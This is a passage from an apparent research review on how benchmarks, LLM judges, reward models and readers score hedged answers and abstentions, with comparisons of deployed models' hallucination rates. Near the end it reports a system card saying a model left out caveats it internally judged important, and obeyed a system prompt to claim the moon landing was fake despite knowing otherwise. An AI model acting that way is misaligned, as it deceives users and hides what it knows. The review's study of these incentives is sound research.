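| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | A language model checks whether the answer is equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
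| SWE-bench | A software patch passes the tests or fails | None |
| WildBench | A language model rates the reply from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Kalai and colleagues had to use some judgement to decide whether IFEval and WildBench give credit for abstaining. IFEval combines several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a text avoids commas. An abstention could conceivably pass, but they consider this unlikely and unintended, so they record no credit. WildBench, which uses real users' requests, has a rubric that gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" would therefore probably earn some points, but fewer than a fair reply containing a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording, not from graded abstentions.

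Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some other tests give credit for abstaining. HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias on which "I don't know" is often the right answer, and newer tests such as AA-Omniscience deduct points for errors. The count is also weak evidence about how hedges are scored, because a multiple-choice letter or a software patch leaves no room for one.

Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows more clearly how much abstaining lowers a model's accuracy. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% right against o4-mini's 20.2%. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more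 right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones.

The same incentive can stop a developer from adopting a factuality intervention. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures below for right answers are the paper's accuracy figures, and those for wrong answers are calculated from its scores with one point deducted per error.

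| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The intervention lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when the scoring deducted a point for each error. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it for every model. Over many such decisions, developers will tend to adopt interventions that keep models answering.

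### Splitting a long answer into claims

Graders can't usefully mark a whole biography right or wrong, so they score its individual claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this approach with *FActScore*. Like the fact checks behind Tian and colleagues' preference pairs, it splits an answer into single claims and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of supported claims, averaged over the prompts the model responds to. An outright abstention therefore doesn't lower the score, as it would on most benchmarks.

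A later method, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then checks it with Google searches. It also rewards an answer for containing enough facts.

If a biography contains the sentence "She was probably born in 1912", the splitter may keep or drop "probably" when it turns the sentence into a claim.

| Year in the reference source | Claim: "She was born in 1912" | Claim: "She was probably born in 1912" |
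|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Supported | Supported |
| 1915 | Not supported | Probably not supported, though a lenient checker might accept it as a reasonable guess |
| "About 1912" | Depends on how exact the checker wants the year to be | Supported |

The word "probably" doesn't affect the score if the year is right. If the year is wrong, the hedge can at most lead to a lenient verdict, and only if it is still there after the answer is split. Neither method gives a partial score to a claim the model presented as doubtful.

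Whether a model hedges a claim or leaves it out affects its score. For example, a model could put ten claims in a biography. It assigns high confidence to six, all of which are right, and lower confidence to the other four, two of which are right. If the model includes those four with hedges, the splitter removes the hedges.

| | Leaves out the four | Hedges the four | Asserts the four |
|---|---|---|---|
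| Right claims | 6 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share supported | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| F1, with ten facts as the goal | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score, reading a hedge as 50% | 0.00 (six claims) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

F1 is the 2024 method's score. It combines precision, the share of claims with support, and recall, the number of supported claims as a share of the number a reader wants. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and a goal of $K$ (where $S$ is no more than $K$), precision is $S/T$ and recall is $S/K$, so

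$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{S}{T} \times \frac{S}{K}}{\frac{S}{T} + \frac{S}{K}} = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim raises $F_1$ on average if the claim's chance of being right is above $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. For the model with six sure claims, that threshold is 6/16, or about 38%. If the score is simply the share of claims that are supported, a new claim has to be more likely to be right than the average claim so far, so a model with six out of six supported cannot raise its score by adding a doubtful claim.

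So the plain share rewards a model for leaving out doubtful facts, while F1 rewards it for including many of them. The reward for leaving facts out may explain why one version of Tian and colleagues' fine-tuning shortened Llama-1's biographies. But under both rules, a model gets the same score whether it hedges a claim or asserts it. Only the Brier score in the last row distinguishes the two, and it requires the grader to turn the wording into a probability.

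### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to mark answers, so the way that model treats hedges can affect the score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing that people had already marked right or wrong. Each answer had a plain version, one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and one with a phrase such as "very confidently". GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked that the results read naturally. Each judge model was given the question, a reference answer and one version of the reply. The results for GPT-4's answers are below.

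| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% |

Most judges became stricter with hedged answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, but GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. Confident phrases usually had only a small effect, which was also mostly a penalty.

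At these rates, a judge could mislead someone testing an intervention. People marked 844 of GPT-4's 1,000 answers as right. As the judge, GPT-4o would accept 81% of the plain versions and 64% of the hedged ones, so an intervention that only deleted hedges would appear to raise accuracy by 17 points. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the same deletion would appear to lower accuracy by about two points.

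Some of the penalty may come from how the hedges are worded. One of the benchmark's examples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could reasonably treat as an abstention. GPT-4o's penalty for hedging a right answer was 6.6 points on New Bing's answers and 19.0 points on GPT-4's.

The experiment also included 823 pairs of one right and one wrong reply to an instruction. When the researchers hedged only the right reply, GPT-4o chose it 88.3% of the time, down from 93.3%, and Llama-3-70B chose it 72.0% of the time, down from 88.5%. Hedging also reversed a ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's replies to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's.

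### Later tests of judges

Reward models matter more than benchmark judges for this question, because training pushes a model directly towards answers that reward models score highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They compared plain answers ("The answer is …") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"). By their standard, a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

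All five reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. These results extend the finding in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour high stated confidence, and show that the bias persisted in newer models, including one that led a standard leaderboard.

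Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias without retraining. They built a direction $p$, of length 1, from hedged and plain answers in the way steering methods do, and removed it from each activation $h$ before computing the reward:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer plain wording on questions where they could already pick out the right answer and hedged wording where they couldn't, so hedging phrases had apparently been obscuring a useful signal.

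Judges also mark down hedges in tasks without a single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interviews, and hedged answers averaged 2.610 while confident ones averaged 3.276. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed rewritten versions of 504 research papers. More hedging consistently lowered the scores. Adding emphatic words did not reliably raise them, and lowered them further in papers that already hedged heavily. The hiring result is weaker evidence of bias than the review result, because an employer might see a candidate's confidence as relevant. The rewrites changed how confidently a paper was worded and were not meant to change its findings.

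Other recent results point the other way. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, hedged the right ones and made the wrong ones assertive ("It is definitively established that …"). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of 500 pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. Invented citations misled the same judges far more, lowering Gemma's success rate to 51.0%. The paper reports no score for unaltered pairs, so we don't know exactly how much hedging lowered accuracy, but for Claude the drop can hardly be more than one point. TruthfulQA is also an old public benchmark of common misconceptions, and a judge that recognizes the misconception is unlikely to rely much on tone.

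Some automatic judges even seem to favor hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. In pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The hedges included "suggesting" and "likely", which people also use to describe what a picture implies, so GPT-4V may have been rewarding interpretation instead of doubt.

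The penalty for hedging therefore depends on the judge and the task. Hedges rarely change the verdicts of recent large models when the models can check the facts, but reward models and judges of overall quality often give hedged answers lower scores. Researchers who use a judge to evaluate an intervention can measure this penalty by having the judge score the same answers with and without hedges.

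### What readers prefer and what they infer

People mark hedges down much less when they have the reference answer. In the 2024 experiment, nine people graded 100 answers in plain, confident and hedged versions, with three people per version. The graders' accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% on the confident ones and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The test was small, and it doesn't show which answer people would believe if they had to decide for themselves.

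Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the human annotators who produced preference data for training models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on their choices would learn this bias. The researchers also found that people rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording marks them as certain, so removing "I think" from a wrong answer may be enough to make it persuasive.

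Readers can make use of hedges in an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but", which a count of hedges would treat the same way, had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

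In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own probabilities. Participants read an answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study defines the calibration gap as the difference between readers' confidence and the model's, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

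People overestimated how often the answers were right when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. For example, if a model is 50% sure but its fluent explanation leads readers to infer 85%, wording that conveys about 50% would remove 35 points of excess confidence without changing the answer.

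Given the result about length, fine-tuning that makes answers longer could make readers more confident even if it removes no hedges. A test that only searches for words such as "possibly" would miss this effect.

Misplaced confidence also does harm that doesn't show up in a single question. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged people's trust and performance in a betting game, and that both recovered very slowly. People may prefer a confident answer when they compare two side by side, then trust the system less once they discover its errors, but preference data records only the first reaction.

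These experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Annotators choosing between two answers tend to dislike expressions of uncertainty, while people who have to act on an answer do better when it includes a well-placed hedge. Developers usually collect annotators' preferences because they are cheap to gather.

### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal to state a confidence target in the prompt. In this version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so answering and abstaining still have the same expected score when the chance of being right is $t$.

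Google's, OpenAI's, xAI's and Anthropic's models all abstained more as the stated confidence target rose from 0 to 0.9. With a target of 0.5, stating the rule also improved every model's score. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 on a scale where an error loses one point. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still answered too often, and scored worse than a program that always abstains. Such a program scores zero, so fewer than 75% and 90% of their attempted answers, respectively, were right.

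Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models use the number at all. The main experiments covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages in four model families. Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule, then repeated the test with one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

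| Prompt | No rule | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The rule requires more abstention at higher targets, but these models didn't abstain more as the target rose across its three values. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the extra line and 5.5 points without it, while adding the line raised abstention by about 70 points. A sentence that allowed "I don't know" without setting a target produced 55% abstention.

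Models were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model that abstains at a target of 0.5 should not answer the same question at 0.9 unless its confidence has changed. Across five targets, one model made such reversals on up to 40% of questions, though the average was 13.5%. Some reversals may not be mistakes, because stating a target might itself change a model's confidence.

A model may misjudge which questions to answer because it can't tell how likely it is to be right, but Moon also tried supplying that probability. The prompt included the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." The model should then give the answer at a target of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means perfect use of the target and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored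 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when these two answered questions themselves with the extra line in the prompt, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three points.

Moon also compared the models' decisions with a cutoff applied by software. The cutoff worked like Terven and colleagues' simple filter and used the model's assessment of its own answer, calibrated on labelled questions.

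| Target | Answered by the models, with the extra line | Attempted accuracy | Answered with the software cutoff | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The models' behaviour happens to suit a target of about 0.8, whatever target the prompt states. The software cutoff is designed to adjust to the target, and at 0.5 it scored clearly higher. But it depends on suitable labels. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA at a target of 0.75, it scored below a program that always abstains.

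Training didn't reliably fix the problem. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on questions with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier target that wasn't in the training data. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to over 90%. Wu and colleagues and Terven and colleagues had similar trouble using reinforcement learning to train models to follow a stated target.

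### Paying for abstention

The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked the model to state its confidence as well as decide whether to answer, told it the points for each outcome, and gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, which means $p$ is above 70%.

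After each abstention, Zong and colleagues had the model give its best guess to check whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers. They subtracted the share of right answers it withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld, so random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. The table below gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with the last column calculated from the announced points.

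| Prompt or method | Questions answered | Attempted accuracy | Quality of abstention | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 47% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 78% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Software cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 68% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | – | 0.40 |

I-CALM made the model abstain far more often, mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Under the announced scoring, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% likely to be right. But only 65% of the answers it gave were right, so it still answered too often and would have earned more points by always abstaining. The simple instruction to admit uncertainty earned the most points, although it made the model withhold more than half of its right answers.

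The simple instruction was less useful on other models. With it, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions, a problem I-CALM avoided. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, I-CALM was also better at selecting which questions to abstain on than a software cutoff on stated confidence. Averaged over the three models, its abstention quality was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions.

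Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the prompt's three components. This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that raising the reward hardly mattered. Moon suggests that it matters whether abstaining earns anything, but not how much. Other evidence fits this explanation. According to Moon's review of earlier work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was at least 10% sure of, and a separate study found that abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty for errors grew.

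Stating a rule makes most models abstain more, often on the right questions, but no model in these experiments reliably abstained at the stated threshold. A high abstention rate alone can't show that a model has weighed its confidence against the penalty for an error.

The experiments on benchmarks, judges and readers show an incentive to sound certain, but not that any particular intervention made a model sound more certain because of it. When a judge's scores rise by 17 points, the gain could come from corrected facts, deleted hedges or both.

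## What deployed models do when they do not know

Companies combine many kinds of training in the models they sell, and they rarely disclose which one changed a particular behaviour. Tests of these models therefore can't isolate the effect of a single factuality method. They can show whether models that state fewer falsehoods also admit ignorance less often, and in this respect the models of two leading developers have moved in opposite directions over the past year.

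### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Much of the evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer, such as a date or a number. Models can't search the web, and they are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

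A grading model then sorts the replies into four categories. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so "I think it's 28.0" should get the same grade as "28.0".

For a model with $c$ correct replies, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, the two main measures are

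$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. A program that always abstained would score zero, which would have put it fourth among 36 models at launch.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answers wrongly or declines to answer, not by all questions. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, a model can look worse on this measure by learning more. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it skipped, it still makes 30 errors, but out of 40 questions instead of 60, so the rate rises to 75%.

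The hallucination rate also does not measure how likely a given answer is to be wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest rate at launch, 26%. It got only 16% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions. More than half of its definite answers were therefore wrong. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, but its answers were about equally reliable, with 39% of questions right and 49% wrong.

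### Two leading models and the users they suit

The current results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. As of November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

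The rest of each model's record can be derived from those figures. Let $C$ and $W$ be Carbon's right and wrong answers per 100 questions. Then

$$C - W = 54, \qquad W = 0.11\,(100 - C) \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = \frac{65}{1.11} \approx 58.6, \quad W \approx 4.6$$

That leaves about 37 questions on which Carbon was neither right nor wrong. Fable 5.1 gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which leaves 10 that were neither. This implies a hallucination rate of 22/32, or 69%. Rounding in the published scores could move these numbers by about a point.

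"Neither" includes partially correct answers as well as abstentions, but partially correct answers are probably rare. At launch, one model attempted only 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%. Claude 4.5 Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38%, so it was almost certainly the model at 42%, with about 4% of its replies partially correct.

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon per 100 questions, and 17 more wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table, also derived, shows both models' scores under different penalties for wrong answers.

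| Points lost per error | Confidence target | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

The two models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.35. Fable 5.1 scores higher below that penalty, and Carbon scores higher above it. Fable 5.1 therefore suits someone who can easily check an answer, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway or a researcher who wants a name to look up. Carbon suits someone who will act on the answer without checking it, because about 7% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 24% of Fable 5.1's. The prompt didn't state a penalty, and either model might behave differently if a user stated one.

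A model can also be too cautious. Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the family, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means Argon got at most about 49% of the questions right. Carbon gave at least nine or ten more right answers per 100 questions and only two or three more wrong ones, so most users would be better off with Carbon.

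Carbon's results also bear on the conjecture by Yona and colleagues that discrimination can't improve much. The highest AUROC they collected was 0.85. If Carbon's confidence followed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimate for TruthRL, an AUROC of 0.85 would fit its results only if it could get about 78% of the questions right when made to answer them all. The highest accuracy of any model on the test is 68%. Either Carbon could answer far more questions correctly than it does, or it discriminates better than the earlier methods did. The mixture of topics may help, because a model could learn to abstain on whole subjects where it is weak.

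### How the leaders changed in a year

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark released on November 16, found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. The best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Scores were low partly by design, since the firm had tried the questions on leading models and kept the set difficult. Later that month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, which brought the number of models above zero to four out of 40, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

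Scores then rose quickly. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and Doroshenko's April list put Claude Opus 4.7 second of 367 entries with 26. A net score alone doesn't show whether a model answered more questions correctly or guessed less often. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had kept its predecessor's hallucination rate of 88%, it would have needed about 64% accuracy to reach 33. If it abstained more often, it could have reached the same score with fewer correct answers.

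The table below separates the right, wrong and neither shares for the models with two published measures. Each share is either published or derived in the same way as before.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
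| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

In 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, while Google's guessed at nearly everything. A year later, Google's leading model had a lower hallucination rate than Anthropic's. The Claude models had become much more accurate and made fewer errors, but declined to answer far less often. The Gemini models' abstention rate changed more than their accuracy.

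The benchmark's questions changed, and most models score lower on version 1.1, so the accuracy columns understate how much the newer models learned. We can estimate the size of this effect from Anthropic's scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57 (57 on the benchmark's usual scale) from September 2026, before version 1.1 existed. Fable 5.1 scored 46 on version 1.1. If that drop came entirely from removing questions the model had answered correctly, about a fifth of the questions were removed. If Gemini 3 Pro had also answered all of those correctly, its accuracy on the remaining questions would be about 41% instead of 53%. Google's gain in accuracy would then be about 18 points, still well below the 30-point rise in replies that were neither right nor wrong.

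This problem affects the hallucination rate much less. The rate excludes right answers, so removing questions that nearly every model gets right should hardly change it. A new set of questions therefore can't explain a fall from 88% to 11%.

There is little sign that scores rose because models were trained on the 600 original questions that Artificial Analysis published to help developers. Across the 86 models it tested when version 1.1 came out, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers may still have trained for this style of question, and they have more reason to than they did in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests behind the firm's headline ranking of models. So at least one prominent ranking includes a test that penalizes guessing, unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues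 reviewed.

Abstentions could have fallen between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1 because the newer model learned the answers to questions the older one skipped, or because it now guesses at those questions while getting others right. The totals are consistent with both explanations, so this evidence does not show that Anthropic traded uncertainty for accuracy in the strict sense.

### A small step towards guessing

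Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, on the same questions, so the comparison is cleaner. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

If the net score barely moved, Mythos 5.1 must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. Assuming its other answers changed little, it was therefore right roughly half the time when it answered questions on which Mythos 5 would have abstained. The change makes no difference to a user with a confidence target of 0.5, but it leaves users worse off if an error harms them more than a right answer helps them.

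The previous generation of models already tended to guess instead of declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both net score and accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucination. It answered enough questions correctly to offset its wrong guesses in the net score.

### Accuracy and abstention on SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA and its 2025 revision, SimpleQA Verified, also test recall of single facts about obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues plotted leading models' published results on the revised version, comparing accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions each model attempted. The two values are equal when a model answers every question. They were nearly equal for most frontier models, which rarely declined to answer. The models whose attempted answers were more reliable declined many questions and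 gave fewer right answers overall. No model scored high on both measures.

Part of that pattern could come from comparing models of different sizes, since a small model that abstains a lot may also have learned fewer facts. But Kalai and colleagues tested a single model, GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA with two prompts, and abstaining still reduced its number of right answers by about a quarter.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 59% accuracy and 93% attempted accuracy on AA-Omniscience would place it nearer the empty corner of that plot than models such as Gemini 3 Pro, with 53% and 56%. The comparison is rough because the questions are different, but it suggests that the corner was empty because of the limits of 2025's models, not because of a fixed limit.

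### What developers report about their own models

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

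These are real conversations, so they represent ordinary use better than trivia questions do. But the section on hallucinations gives no abstention rate or measure of calibration. A reply can avoid error by getting the facts right, declining to answer or making fewer claims, and the two measures don't distinguish among these. They also don't show whether the remaining errors are hedged.

The choice of conversations adds two further problems. If some of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions selected because that model failed on them, which would exaggerate its successor's advantage. The sample also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it leaves out the errors that matter most here, confident ones that users believed.

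Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Those caveats concern safety, but training a model to drop them might also make it drop hedges about facts. Counting its factual hedges before and after the training would show whether it does.

Another of OpenAI's tests does measure whether a model discloses a limit. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the test checks whether the final message says so. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. A missing tool is easier to detect than a gap in memory, so this improvement may not extend to facts the model can only partly recall.

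Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model hallucinated less than earlier ones in an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations. "Hallucination" here mainly means misreporting inputs, such as the contents of a file or something the user had said. On factual questions from memory, the model gave more wrong answers than its predecessor.

The card also reports that in some conversations Mythos 5.1 internally represented a caveat as important but left it out of its reply. To find these cases, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into plain language, and an investigating model compared the translations with what Mythos 5.1 had written. This is rare evidence of such omissions in a commercial model, but the researchers mostly examined conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, so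 it doesn't show how common they are.

Better calibration wouldn't prevent some confident falsehoods, because they don't come from missing knowledge. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, it would follow a system prompt's instruction to say the moon landing was fake, after noting in its reasoning that this was false and judging that saying it would do little harm.

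Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to plan biological research. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. The card uses "calibrated" loosely, since nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. The passage still points to a kind of overconfidence that a quiz with one-word answers can't detect.

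### Abstentions without hedges, and short answers without long ones

AA-Omniscience scores all of Fable 5.1's 22 wrong answers per 100 questions the same, whether or not the model hedged them. A version that hedged all 22 and none of its right answers would be better for almost everyone than one that hedged none, because readers would know which answers to check. Both versions would have a net score of 46. The benchmark therefore can't show whether hedges on a model's remaining errors have become more or less common since 2025.

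The abstentions it does count are replies to a prompt with an instruction to abstain. People seldom add such an instruction to their questions, and without it a model may abstain far less, as GPT-5 mini did in Zong and colleagues' experiments. Carbon may therefore abstain less in ordinary chats than it did in the test.

How well a model abstains on single quiz questions gives little indication of how it handles uncertain claims in long answers. A quiz question specifies which fact to supply, but a model writing a biography chooses which facts to include. It might omit uncertain claims, hedge them or state them as plainly as the rest. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 20 claims in a biography had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of such biographies would contain at least one error.

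## How to test whether an intervention has removed honest uncertainty

Benchmarks that count only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't show whether a model has stopped hedging its wrong answers. Most research on hallucinations also doesn't separate hedged errors from confident ones. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 40% of papers counted any factual error as a hallucination, and only 35% required the error to be confident or plausible.

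### Sorting errors by whether rewording fixes them

Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions. They sorted the questions each model got wrong into three groups:

- Semantic illusion: the model gets the answer right under at least one other wording, instruction or decoding setting.
- Confabulation: the model never gets it right and never expresses doubt.
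- Expressed uncertainty: the model never gets it right, but hedges or abstains at least once.

The researchers sorted the questions twice. They first used three instructions that asked only for an answer, then added a fourth that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The arrows below show the effect of adding the fourth instruction. The last three rows cover the seven methods that rely on uncertainty.

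| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
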